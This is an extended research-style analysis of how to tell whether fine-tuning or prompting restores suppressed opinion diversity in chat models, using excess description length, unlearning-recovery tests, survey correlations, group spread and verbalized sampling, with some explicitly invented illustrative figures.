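Counting examples is a crude way to tell elicitation from teaching, because one example can contain a single bit of information or several thousand. Excess description length (EDL) instead measures, in bits, how much information a model took from its training data and can use on new questions. Donoway and colleagues devised it because they reasoned that a model with a hidden ability needs only enough information to select that ability, while a model without it has to learn the ability from the data.

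### Loss as the length of a message

Any model's predictions can be used to encode data. If a model gives an outcome probability p, an efficient code can transmit that outcome in −log₂ p bits, which is the model's loss on it. Better predictions therefore make the message shorter.

Donoway and colleagues explain EDL with a story about two people. In a version with survey data, Alice has fine-tuned a chat model on questions and respondents' answers, and wants Bob to have the same fine-tuned model. Bob has the original chat model and the questions, but not the answers. Sending the new weights could take billions of bits, so Alice sends the answers:

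1. Alice and Bob agree on every detail of the training procedure, including the learning rate and the order of the questions.
2. Alice encodes the first answer using the original model's probabilities and sends it.
3. Bob decodes it with his own copy of the model.
4. Both of them train their copies on that answer, so the two models stay identical.
5. They do the same with each later answer, always using the latest version of the model, until Bob has them all.
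6. If the procedure includes more passes through the data, Bob runs them himself, because Alice has nothing left to send.

The length of Alice's message is the sum of the losses on all the answers, each measured just before the model first trains on that answer. Later passes add nothing to the message, so training on one demonstration a thousand times gives a message of the same length as training on it once.

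Part of the message would be necessary even with a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what each respondent will say. EDL subtracts what the finished model would need for the same number of new answers:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples from the same source. EDL is the area between the first-pass loss curve and a horizontal line at L_test. Researchers can calculate it from an ordinary training log and one test.

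Because L_test is measured on new examples, memorizing the training answers does not raise EDL. EDL can be negative if extra passes make the model worse at predicting new answers. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is zero or more on average, provided no update is expected to make the model worse on new data.

It is less clear that this area measures information in the weights. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) interprets a nearly identical area as the description length of the trained model, but subtracts the finished model's loss on the training examples, so memorized answers do count. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) provides some of the missing theory by proving that prequential regret, a close relative of EDL, is an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters, relative to the parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce.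 This supports reading such areas as upper limits on what a model learned rather than exact amounts.

### Counting bits on the education question

On the education question, the invented chat model's loss averages 3.09 bits per answer, which is 1.60 above the minimum of 1.49. Suppose that every question in a survey has these figures, that each training example is one person's answer to a different question, and that the excess on new questions decays exponentially during fine-tuning:

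excess after i examples = 1.6 × e^(−i/τ)

The time constant τ is the number of examples needed to reduce the excess to 37 percent of its starting value. If training continues until the excess is gone, the area under the curve is 1.6 × τ bits. A time constant of 20 examples gives 32 bits, and one of 2,000 gives 3,200. Both time constants are invented, but they illustrate the kind of contrast EDL should show between a model that already encodes the public's views and one that has to learn them.

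For a run of 300 examples with τ = 20, Alice's message takes about 479 bits. Sending 300 new answers using the finished model would take 300 × 1.49 = 447 bits, which is 32 fewer.

A run that stops before the excess is gone absorbs less. The area above its final loss is 1.6τ × [1 − (1 + n/τ)e^(−n/τ)], which gives these values:

| Examples | Excess removed (τ = 20) | Bits absorbed | Bits per example | Excess removed (τ = 2,000) | Bits absorbed | Bits per example |
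|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 78% | 14 | 0.47 | 1% | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 100% | 32 | 0.11 | 14% | 33 | 0.11 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 32 | 0.01 | 78% | 1,415 | 0.47 |
| 30,000 | 100% | 32 | 0.001 | 100% | 3,200 | 0.11 |

At 300 examples, the two runs have absorbed almost the same number of bits, but one has closed the whole gap and the other has hardly started to close it. A small EDL is therefore a sign of elicitation only if the model also improved a lot, which is how Donoway and colleagues use it.

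Their second sign is how bits per example changes as the dataset grows. It should fall from the start under elicitation, but may rise first under teaching. In the table, it falls for the fast run and rises up to several thousand examples for the slow one. But on this curve, bits per example always rises until n reaches about 1.79τ, which is 36 examples for the fast run. A researcher who started with datasets of five or ten examples would therefore see a rise in both runs.

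Survey data make it possible to avoid the coincidence at 300 examples. EDL subtracts the finished model's loss because the best achievable loss is usually unknown. Surplus description length, an earlier measure that Donoway and colleagues build on, subtracts the best achievable loss instead. For a survey question, that loss can be calculated from the published percentages, and here it is 1.49 bits. After 300 examples, the surplus is 32 bits for the fast run and 446 bits for the slow one, because it includes the amount by which each finished model's loss still exceeds the best achievable loss. A study of a few hundred opinion examples would benefit from reporting both measures.

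### What the toy models predict for opinions

Donoway and colleagues also work through several simplified cases of learning, which they offer as illustrations because real training mixes all of these effects.

In the simplest case, the labels are random. The training answers then don't help predict new ones, so EDL should be zero however long the training lasts. This holds for a model that starts out giving the options equal probability, but not for a narrowed chat model. If a chat model puts 97 percent probability on one of four options and the answers are random, its average loss starts at 4.99 bits, and it can get down to 2 bits just by flattening its probabilities. With τ = 20, that improvement would count as 60 bits of absorbed information, even though the data contain no opinions. A chat model's EDL on survey answers could therefore be well above zero even if it learned nothing about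 the public.

Another toy model explains how one example can bring out a large ability. A learner considers m rules equally likely, then sees an example whose label only one of them predicts. The learner had given that label a probability of 1/m, so transmitting it takes log₂ m bits. With 1,024 rules, that is 10 bits, even if the label is only a yes or a no. The learner can then use the rule for every later prediction. The paper's formal statement limits one example to the logarithm of the number of possible labels. That limit holds on average, but a surprising label can exceed it.

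Fine-tuning might restore varied opinions by changing which of two existing ways of answering the chat model uses. Suppose one is its usual narrow way, the other imitates a random member of the public, and the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the first, which is about 10 bits. Each survey answer favors the second way by 1.6 bits on average, so about six answers would make the two equally likely, and the whole switch would take around 10 bits. A neural network doesn't update this efficiently, so the true figure would probably be higher. The switch can also take this few bits only if the model already encodes what percentage of the public gives each answer, since six answers can select a way of answering but can't supply the percentages for hundreds of questions.

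Teaching new opinions is closer to the coverage model, in which a task consists of K separate facts and an example of one fact teaches nothing about the others. After n random examples, the expected share of facts still unknown is about e^(−n/K). This is the same exponential curve as before, with K as the time constant, so the slow run in the table could describe a model learning 2,000 unrelated facts. For 1,500 survey questions and a saving of 1.6 bits on each, the total would be 2,400 bits. Bits per example would peak at 0.48 after about 2,700 examples, then fall as more examples repeated known facts. After 300 examples, the model would have absorbed 42 bits, less than 2 percent of the total.

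Whether this kind of learning counts depends on the test questions. In the coverage model, training and test examples come from the same pool of facts. If all the test questions are new, unrelated facts can't help, and any improvement has to come from a general rule, links between opinions or what the model knew before. Using only new test questions is better for testing restoration, but each question should then appear only once in training. If the training data held fifty people's answers to one question, the model would soon predict the later ones better than it predicts answers to new questions, which would lower EDL, possibly below zero.

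In the last case, a model quickly learns a format, such as "The answer is X", but learns much more slowly which X is right. Bits per example can therefore dip after the model learns the format, then rise again as it learns the content. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

That precaution isn't enough for opinions, because the easy part, spreading probability over the options, affects the answer letter itself. On the education question, a model that gives the favorite its true share and splits the rest equally removes 1.36 of the 1.60 bits of excess loss, or 85 percent. Only the remaining 0.24 bits depend on knowing that "important, but not a top priority" is more popular than the last two options.

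If fine-tuning undoes the flattening with a time constant of 20 examples, this adds 27 bits to the EDL, whether or not the model already contains information about public opinion. If the model already contains the minority views and recovers them at the same speed, they add another 5 bits. If it has to learn them, with a time constant of 2,000 examples, they eventually add 477 bits, but only about 5 of those after 300 examples. Both runs would then have an EDL of 32 bits, but the first would have a final loss of 1.49 bits and the second 1.69. A test on 1,000 people's answers could detect that difference, since the standard error of the average loss would be about 0.03 bits. EDL therefore needs separate checks when a model's answers have been flattened.

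Averages can also hide changes in the views of small groups. A rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the test examples lowers the average loss by only πΔ. If a fine-tune restored the opinions of a religious group that supplies 1 percent of the answers, and saved 1.6 bits on each of those answers, the average loss would fall by 0.016 bits. Researchers would have to calculate EDL for that group separately to notice the change.

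### Elicitation and teaching in practice

The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, tests the measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Often, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance.

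In their main experiments, Donoway and colleagues used Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. In the most persuasive experiment, they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, then measured EDL on the target task. This reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and reversed the trend in bits per example. Comparing an easy task with a hard one would not separate prior knowledge from difficulty, but here the target task stayed the same, so prior knowledge is the better explanation.

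They also shuffled the labels at random, and EDL fell to nearly zero, which confirms that long training alone doesn't produce a high EDL. But the chat model in the random-label example above starts out far too confident, so the same check on opinion data might still give a substantial EDL.

The limit on how much an adapter can absorb also differed between elicitation and teaching. Small adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit in teaching. The teaching limit is within a factor of a few of the 2 to 3.4 bits that Tan and colleagues' adapters could memorize, which suggests that storage space is the constraint. The elicitation limit is far lower, so something else must limit those adapters. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for both limits is still unknown.

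An opinion fine-tune of ordinary size would fall far below either limit. With an initial excess of 1.6 bits per answer, 300 answers can contribute at most 480 bits on average, or 0.00002 bits per parameter for an adapter with 20 million parameters. Shrinking the adapter until it fails might not distinguish eliciting from teaching either. At 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, the 32 bits of the fast run would need 320 to 3,200 parameters. At 1 bit per parameter, the 3,200 bits of the slow run would need 3,200 parameters. Teaching takes a hundred times as many bits but may store many more of them per parameter, so the two adapters could fail at a similar size.

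The number of bits also depends on how accessible an ability is, not only on whether the model has it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the shortest programs that could adapt a model to a task at successive stages of its training. During pretraining, strong performance was possible but often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. Alignment training, by contrast, may have made varied opinions harder to reach without removing them from the weights. Restoring them would then take many bits and look like teaching, even though the model had never lost them.

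A low EDL can mislead too. Fine-tuning hardly improved the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, so its test loss would have stayed high and its EDL low. The low EDL would show only that the model had absorbed little from fine-tuning, even though it already had the skill.

### Difficulties with survey answers

EDL depends on the training algorithm, which matters a good deal for small datasets. If a researcher cuts the learning rate to a tenth and the model learns a tenth as fast, the time constant in the fast run rises from 20 to 200, and its eventual EDL rises from 32 to 320 bits. Larger batches also raise EDL, because the model encodes every answer in a batch before updating on any of them. If a single batch of 300 answers closed the whole gap in one step, EDL would be 480 bits. Training settings alone can therefore produce the tenfold difference that separated elicitation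 from teaching in the arithmetic experiments. A chat model's EDL means little unless it can be compared with that of another model trained with the same settings.

Opinion data are also noisy. In arithmetic, a good model's loss can approach zero, but here it can't fall below 1.49 bits, and the number of bits needed to encode one person's answer varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 1. Over 300 answers, the length of Alice's message has a standard deviation of 17 bits from chance alone. A test set of 300 answers adds the same variance, which raises the standard deviation to about 24 bits. A single small run therefore could not distinguish an EDL of 32 bits from zero with any confidence.

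Training on full percentages, as Suh, Cao and Jo did, could remove the noise, but the training logs would no longer correspond to Alice's message. Bob can't train on percentages he hasn't received, and sending them would take up to 17.4 bits per question, far more than the 3.09 bits for one person's answer. Applying the EDL formula to those logs would therefore understate how much information the model had received.

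A better solution is to train on one person's answer at a time, but calculate the average number of bits needed to send an answer from the published percentages. The model still receives only what Alice would send, but her random choice of respondent no longer directly affects the score. Sorensen and colleagues' Spectrum Tuning already trains on individual outputs in a single pass, so it fits the definition fairly well, but its batches of 2,048 sequences would inflate the result.

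A falling loss doesn't guarantee that a model behaves differently. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on as few as 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter version regained much of its reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse, although their loss on held-out data fell. By EDL, these smaller models would have appeared to learn something useful. An opinion fine-tune could also teach a model many bits about answer letters without changing how it converses, much as Jo's did.

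### A first measurement on opinions

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an EDL measurement on opinion data. The closest substitute is the learning curve from Suh and colleagues, in which the distance between the models' answers and people's answers fell roughly as a power of the number of examples. If the excess loss followed a similar law with a small exponent, the two signs of elicitation would conflict. Bits per example would fall from the start, as in elicitation, but the total would grow without limit, as in teaching. Their curve can't settle the question because it measures distance rather than loss and comes from base models trained on percentages.

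The locked-opinion experiment would be a good place to start because it resembles the one in which researchers taught a model multiplication in advance. The locked model has already learned the invented percentages for 1,500 questions, and the control model has not. A researcher could train both models on individual answers drawn at random from those percentages, using identical settings and no password, then test them on further answers to the same questions. Both would have to learn to spread their answers, but only the control would also have to learn which minority views are popular.

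If opinions behave like arithmetic, the control should need 10 to 100 times as many bits as the locked model to reach the same loss. The target loss would have to be below 1.73 bits, because flattening alone can reach 1.73 if every question resembles the one on education. With a higher target, the two models might need about the same number of bits.

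## Controls that separate restored opinion from noise and imported answers

Fine-tuning can bring a chat model's answers closer to a survey's results by restoring suppressed opinions, by teaching the model new ones, or by making its answers less lopsided. To tell these causes apart, researchers need comparisons in which one of them cannot operate.

### How well a model can score without knowing anything

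A model with no information about American opinion can give each option on the education question 25 percent. Averaging those shares with the public's gives 39.4, 29.5, 16.6 and 14.5 percent, with an entropy of 1.88 bits. The mean of the public's entropy and the model's is (1.49 + 2) / 2 = 1.74 bits, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1.88 − 1.74 = 0.14. The invented chat model has a higher divergence, 0.22, even though it picks the public's most popular answer.

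Raising the chat model's temperature to 3.65 works even better, also without adding information. In the table, the base model is assumed to have a divergence of 0.04.

| Source of the answers | Shares (percent) | Divergence | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Equal weights | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.14 | 44% |
| Chat model at temperature 3.65 | 54, 15, 15, 15 | 0.06 | 89% |
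| Base model (assumed) | not specified | 0.04 | 100% |

Here, a model that does not distinguish a view held by a third of the public from one held by 4 percent still recovers 89 percent of the gap, so that score alone does not show that a fine-tune succeeded.

On OpinionQA, equal weights would have produced about two thirds of the improvement that Suh and colleagues achieved by fine-tuning the chat version of Llama-2. A random resample of the human respondents has a Wasserstein distance of 0.031 from the full group, which is about the lowest a model could be expected to reach. The tuned model closed 47 percent of the gap between equal weights and that resample, and 34 percent on the General Social Survey. The gap-recovered formula gives much higher figures of 147 and 133 percent.

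Some benchmarks build this reference into the score. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, use

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, equal weights))

where TV is the total variation distance (in practice they average the denominator over each dataset). Equal weights score 0 and a perfect match scores 100. Ten of their 45 models scored below zero, and the best reached 40.8. On the education question alone, the invented chat model would score −14, but the same model at temperature 3.65 would score 51. Equal weights are therefore too easy a reference on their own, and a fine-tune should also have to beat the chat model at its best single temperature. In Jo's experiment, that temperature accounted for more than half of the improvement.

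Another check is to test the model on questions where people nearly agree. If the public splits 95, 3, 1 and 1 percent, the invented chat model matches this split almost exactly, with a divergence below 0.01. Raising the temperature to 3.65 increases the divergence to 0.18. Flattening the answers makes predictions worse on these questions but better on questions that divide people, so an average over both kinds can hide the harm. Hu, Baumann and colleagues found the reverse for instruction tuning, which improved predictions on questions with a consensus and worsened them on questions that divide people.

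### Controls and the explanations they remove

| Control | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Compare with equal weights and the chat model's best temperature | The answers only became flatter |
| Fine-tune on irrelevant text | Any further training loosens the narrowing |
| Fine-tune on shuffled survey results | The model learned the usual shape of survey answers, not their content |
| Test on subjects absent from training | The model memorized the training results |
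| Give the base model the same fine-tune | The data would improve any model |
| Train on the base model's answers, not survey results | The survey supplied the opinions |
| Test on surveys newer than the model's training text | The model recited published results |

Researchers can shuffle the percentages in several ways, each of which removes different information. Assigning each question's percentages to random options preserves the amount of disagreement but removes all information about which views are popular. A model trained on this data does best by giving every option equal weight, so it should score about 0.14 on the education question. A stricter version leaves the favorite's share in place and shuffles the rest. The best prediction is then close to 54, 15, 15 and 15 percent, and a model needs information about minority views to improve on it. Researchers can also give each question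 another question's percentages in their original order, which tests for the tendency Cao and colleagues found to predict where on a list answers usually fall. Random labels contain almost no generalizable information by Donoway and colleagues' measure, but training on them can still improve an overconfident chat model's score.

Irrelevant text has to be chosen carefully as a control, because training on it can narrow or widen the range of a model's answers. Quizzes with right answers narrowed that range in Sorensen and colleagues' base models, and ordinary web pages might widen it in a chat model.

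Fine-tuning the base model on the same data is most informative when the dataset is small. With thousands of examples, the tuned chat and base models ended up close together, which is consistent with fine-tuning either restoring suppressed opinions or teaching new ones. With 50 or 100 examples, the chat model should nearly match the tuned base model if it only needed to change how it answers, but should still be well behind if it had lost the information.

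Survey results contain information from outside the base and chat models, whereas the base model's answers contain only what was in its weights before alignment training began. A researcher would discard the invalid answers, train the chat model on the rest and test it on other questions. If the base model's mistakes about the public reappear on those questions, the chat model has probably returned to its old views. But models trained on similar web text share many errors, so the tuned model's mistakes should also resemble those of its own base model more than those of another developer's base model.

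Pew published the education result in 2019, so most current models could have been trained on it. Hu, Baumann and colleagues accept that such contamination is a risk but argue that asking for a group's distribution largely avoids it. That is plausible where they calculated the distribution themselves from individual responses, but less convincing for Pew's surveys, because Pew publishes the percentages. A newer survey solves the problem only if its questions are also new, since a model may have learned the results of an earlier round. The survey must also be newer than the chat model's training data, which may end later than the base model's.

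### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Research on *unlearning*, which is training intended to make a model forget something, has already combined several of these controls. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wanted to know whether unlearning deletes facts or only makes them hard to get at. Their test works as follows:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of various events in the twentieth century.
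2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on 628 of the facts.
4. Test it on another 157.

Learning when one event happened reveals almost nothing about when another did, so if the model answers the 157 test questions correctly, the answers must have stayed in its weights. This is a cleaner test than counting how many examples a model needs to relearn something, because it doesn't require a threshold for what counts as few.

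Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried three unlearning methods. One raises the model's loss on the facts, another disrupts its internal activations on related prompts, and the last trains it on wrong answers. They compared each result with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

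For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method when unlearning had left the model's other knowledge almost intact. Unlearning had therefore hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

The formula slightly overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. The questions are multiple choice, and with four options, guessing gives the right answer 25 percent of the time. If the original model got 60 percent right, guessing alone would produce a recovery rate of 42 percent, and a rate of 88 percent would mean the model had regained 79 percent of its accuracy above chance. Even with this correction, most of the information is still in the weights.

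The test can also show that little of the original knowledge remains. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birth years for invented people, then applied the same unlearning methods. Recovery stayed high after the method that disrupts activations but was below 35 percent after the other two. A control model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model got nearly every birth year right, recovery below 35 percent is close to the control's accuracy, which suggests that those two methods left little for retraining to restore.

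They suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial than knowledge from pretraining, and so easier to reverse, although they tested only one such dataset. The locked-opinion experiment also uses fine-tuning to teach a model invented percentages, so its overwritten model might lose those percentages even if a real chat model keeps the opinions it learned in pretraining.

A low recovery rate does not prove that the information is gone, because a model might hide each fact separately. Uncovering 628 facts would then not help recover the other 157. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a difficult case by teaching birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and unlearning some of them only in the second half. Unlearning cut accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 35 percent, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82 percent. Retraining restored accuracy on the targeted birthdays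 to 83 percent, so the test still detected the hidden information.

### Why opinions make the test weaker

A researcher could apply the same design to opinions, with alignment training in place of unlearning. They would fine-tune the chat model on answers to some survey questions, test it on others, and divide its score by that of a base model given the same fine-tune. The score could be how often the model ranks the right option second, as in the locked-opinion experiment, rather than accuracy.

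Opinions are related to one another, unlike birthdays. A training question about cutting school budgets almost reveals the answer to a test question about increasing them. Less similar questions can also help: if the training set includes other policies rated from "a top priority" to "should not be done", a model can learn that the second option is usually the second most common answer, and apply this to education without knowing anything about education. Both kinds of leakage may explain part of the improvement that Jo found from one subject to another. A good score on unseen questions is therefore weaker evidence of suppression than the same score on unseen birthdays.

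For opinions, there is also no equivalent of the model that had never seen the birthdays, because any language model good enough to take a survey has read a great deal about what people think.

Researchers can reduce the leakage by keeping whole subjects and whole answer scales out of training. They can estimate how much remains by comparing the tuned model with a simple program that finds the training question with the most similar wording and copies its percentages. If the model does no better, the training data may explain its success. If it does much better, knowledge from before tuning is the more likely source, though a better program might have narrowed the gap. Only an invented population, with percentages assigned at random, removes the problem completely.

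### Answers that fit together

Suppose 50 percent of a population wants more spending on schools and 50 percent wants more on health care. If these are the same people, 50 percent want both. If the two views are unrelated, only 25 percent do. A model tuned to match one question at a time could reproduce both 50 percent figures exactly and still be wrong about how many people want both.

Correlations between survey questions help detect noise because noise weakens them even when it leaves every percentage unchanged. If a program replaces 30 percent of the answers to each question with random draws from that question's own distribution, the percentages stay the same on average, but every correlation falls by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Most evaluations would miss this drop. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that took correlations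 between questions into account, and proposes a distance measure that does.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for these patterns in OpinionGPT, a set of adapters for the small Phi-3 model, each trained on Reddit posts by members of one group, such as Germans or conservatives. They compared it with Phi-3 given a prompt that named the group. On 193 questions from the World Values Survey, the adapters improved the match with survey answers on individual questions more than prompts did for eight of the ten groups.

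The ranking reversed in a comparison of how answers to different questions vary together. This comparison used each group's average answer to each question to measure which questions rose and fell together from group to group. The model's pattern correlated with the human pattern at 0.09 with the adapters and 0.16 with the prompts. Shuffled human data scored about zero, while two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999. Combining the questions into 12 broad topics raised the prompts' score to 0.24 and lowered the adapters' to −0.02.

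Williams and colleagues suggest that separately trained adapters may diverge, whereas prompts all use the same model. This problem would not affect a single fine-tune covering every group, like that of Suh and colleagues. The Williams study tested one small model. It also compared group averages, so it can't show whether an individual's answers are consistent with one another. But it shows that a fine-tune can improve the usual score while capturing the relations between opinions less accurately.

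Most evidence about simulated individuals comes from models that researchers prompted but did not fine-tune. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) matched 14,000 simulated respondents to real participants in the European Social Survey. Across 15 attitude questions, the simulated answers varied along about five independent dimensions and the human answers along nearly ten. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that generative language models' answers to different questions were too strongly correlated, typically at 0.36, compared with 0.22 for people.

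A successful restoration should lower that 0.36, but noise would too. Replacing 22 percent of the answers at random would lower it to 0.22. The pattern of correlations is harder to fake. In people, questions about the same trait correlate more strongly than questions about different traits, by 0.16 on average. Decision models, another class of simulators in the same audit, came close to the human level of correlation, but most of their answers varied along one general direction instead of following the separate traits.

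Even realistic correlations between answers can be imported from the fine-tuning data. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a copula, a statistical formula for generating data with given percentages and correlations, scored higher than the best language model, although it contains no opinions beyond the numbers supplied to it. Correlations, like percentages, therefore need to be tested on questions outside the fine-tuning data. The same audit also trains classifiers to tell simulated respondents from real ones. A more direct test of restoration would train a classifier to tell the tuned chat model's completed questionnaires from the base model's. If the classifier did no better than chance, the two models would be hard to distinguish by their answers to single questions or by the correlations between them.

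To generate whole questionnaires, a model has to see each simulated person's earlier answers before giving the next one. Sorensen and colleagues ran a test close to this, in which models predicted a person's next World Values Survey answer. Spectrum Tuning from base weights reduced the loss from 1.50 to 1.36 for Gemma, from 1.74 to 1.48 for Qwen and from 1.57 to 1.42 for Llama. Accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points for Qwen but by no more than half a point for the other two, so much of the benefit may have come from better-calibrated confidence rather than better inferences about the person. A simple control would replace the person's earlier answers with answers from many different people. If the loss hardly rose, the model would not be using the relationships between a person's opinions.

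### Groups that differ in the right ways

A model can match the national percentage while getting every group within it wrong. On education spending, a model that imitated party stereotypes might predict that 97 percent of Democrats and 1 percent of Republicans would choose "a top priority", when the real figures are 66 and 36 percent. With equal numbers of each, the model's overall figure would be 49 percent, close to the 51 percent for the real groups.

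Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tracked how group differences changed through alignment training and fine-tuning on survey data. Each model answered World Values Survey questions as real respondents from 12 countries, using a description of about 60 words for each person. The main measure is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. The first group below is Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

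| Model | Accuracy | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, other seven countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3, after instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| The same, fine-tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model spread its answers too widely, but equally in both groups of countries. The first stage of alignment training narrowed the answers and opened a gap between the groups, and the survey fine-tune widened that gap. In Nigeria, only 11 percent of the human spread remained. Asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the tuned model chose "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

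Training on survey data can therefore narrow a model's range of answers. The likely reason is the training method, which rewarded the model for preferring one respondent's answer over another's. Suh, Cao and Jo trained on the full percentages instead, which encourages varied answers. Some narrowing is also inevitable when a model makes a single best guess for each person, as these models did, because a short description doesn't determine anyone's opinions. Ziaei estimates that a perfect guesser would keep about 31 percent of the spread on average, but the spread for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below that. Sampling at a temperature of 1 changed only 3.7 percent of the tuned model's answers. The figures for single countries are rough because they rest on just six test questions.

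The study also shows that spread can easily return without accuracy. Ziaei took 5 percent of the answers from a smaller model that was right only 39 percent of the time. The overall spread rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36, while accuracy fell slightly. The mixture also matched people's distributions a little better, but that doesn't mean the larger model had regained Nigerian opinions.

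Accuracy alone is no better as a measure. A baseline that always gives each question's most common answer is right 52.6 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o, but its answers to a given question never vary.

Neither Williams and colleagues nor Ziaei measured how answers to different questions correlate in a base model, its chat version and the chat version after fine-tuning. That comparison would show whether fine-tuning restores the base model's correlations between answers or only their variety.

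### Matching results to explanations

A single fine-tune can flatten all answers, recover some minority views and teach the model others. The patterns below are predictions of what each effect would tend to produce on its own, after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples or fewer. No study has yet run the full set of tests on opinions.

| Test | Suppressed opinions return | The model learns new opinions | The answers only get noisier |
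|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, compared with the chat model's best temperature | Lower | Lower on subjects close to the training data | No lower |
| Questions on which people nearly agree | Answers stay concentrated | Depends on the training data | Divergence rises |
| Right option in second place, on unrelated subjects | Well above a third | Close to a third | About a third |
| Fine-tune on irrelevant text | May bring back correct minority views | Brings back none | Flattens the answers in much the same way |
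| Same small fine-tune on the base model | Chat model nearly level with it | Chat model well behind | Neither ranks minority views better than before |
| Training on the base model's answers | Its mistakes reappear on unrelated questions | Its mistakes reappear only near the training questions | Its particular mistakes do not reappear |
| New questions asked after the training cutoff | Improvement holds | Improvement fades on unfamiliar subjects | Flatter answers, no better order |
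| Correlations between one person's answers | Move towards the base model's pattern | Improve only where the training data show them | Weaken everywhere |
| Differences between groups absent from training | Return | Mostly missing | Shrink |

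## Recovering varied answers by prompting alone

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights. If rewording a question makes a chat model give varied answers again, and the new wording contains no answers, the variety must come from what the model had already learned. Success with a prompt that is reasonable in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense is therefore better evidence that the model already had an ability than success with fine-tuning, since even a small fine-tuning dataset may have taught it.

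The evidence can still mislead, because any model can give more varied answers if the user simply asks for variety. If someone asks for every possible answer to the education question, each listed once, the model returns all four options with equal weight. This closes 44 percent of the invented chat model's gap without using any information about Americans. A model may also have memorized published polls, which would let it describe the public's opinions without being able to answer as the public does.

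### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced requests such as "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. They compared this with asking for a single answer many times and with asking for a list without probabilities. The table gives averages over eight to ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers. The last column shows how much of the improvement the list achieved without probabilities.

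| Task and measure | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities | Plain list's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, variety of meaning (0 to 100) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 66% |
| Stories, same measure | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59% |
| Jokes, same measure | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 89% |
| Questions with many right answers, share of them named | 10% | 64% | 67% | 95% |
| Simulated donations to charity, distance from real ones | 0.390 | 0.287 | 0.198 | 54% |

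More than half of each improvement came from asking for several answers at once. In human ratings, the probabilities accounted for more of the improvement on some tasks. On a scale from 1 to 4, judges rated the variety of stories at 2.74 for single answers, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, nearly all of the improvement again came from the plain list.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a small retest with GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possible answers when asked for a plain list and 87 percent when also asked for probabilities. Llama covered 92 and 94 percent. When the instructions were in the system prompt, which sets a model's general behavior, asking for probabilities helped both models, though GPT-4o only slightly. Zhang,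 Yu and colleagues found that more capable models gained more from their method, so these two models may be a hard test of it. Neither is newer than the models in the original study.

We know how much of the base model's variety was recovered for only one model family, Tulu 3, which is built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The base model scored 22.5 for variety in creative writing. After preference training, single answers scored 5.3, and asking for probabilities raised this to about 15. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. But that figure is the new score as a share of the base model's score, and single answers already had 24 percent by the same measure. The gap-recovered formula, which counts only the variety lost in training, gives (15 − 5.3) / (22.5 − 5.3), or 56 percent.

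When the prompt asked for probabilities, the score stayed near 15 through all the later training stages, while the score for single answers fell sharply. So most of the loss after the first stage looks like suppression, at least for creative writing. The prompt also did little harm to safety, as the refusal rate for harmful requests across six models fell only from 98.2 to 97.5 percent. In contrast, mixing in 10 percent of Gemma's base weights worsened its result on a test of toxic text by 28 points.

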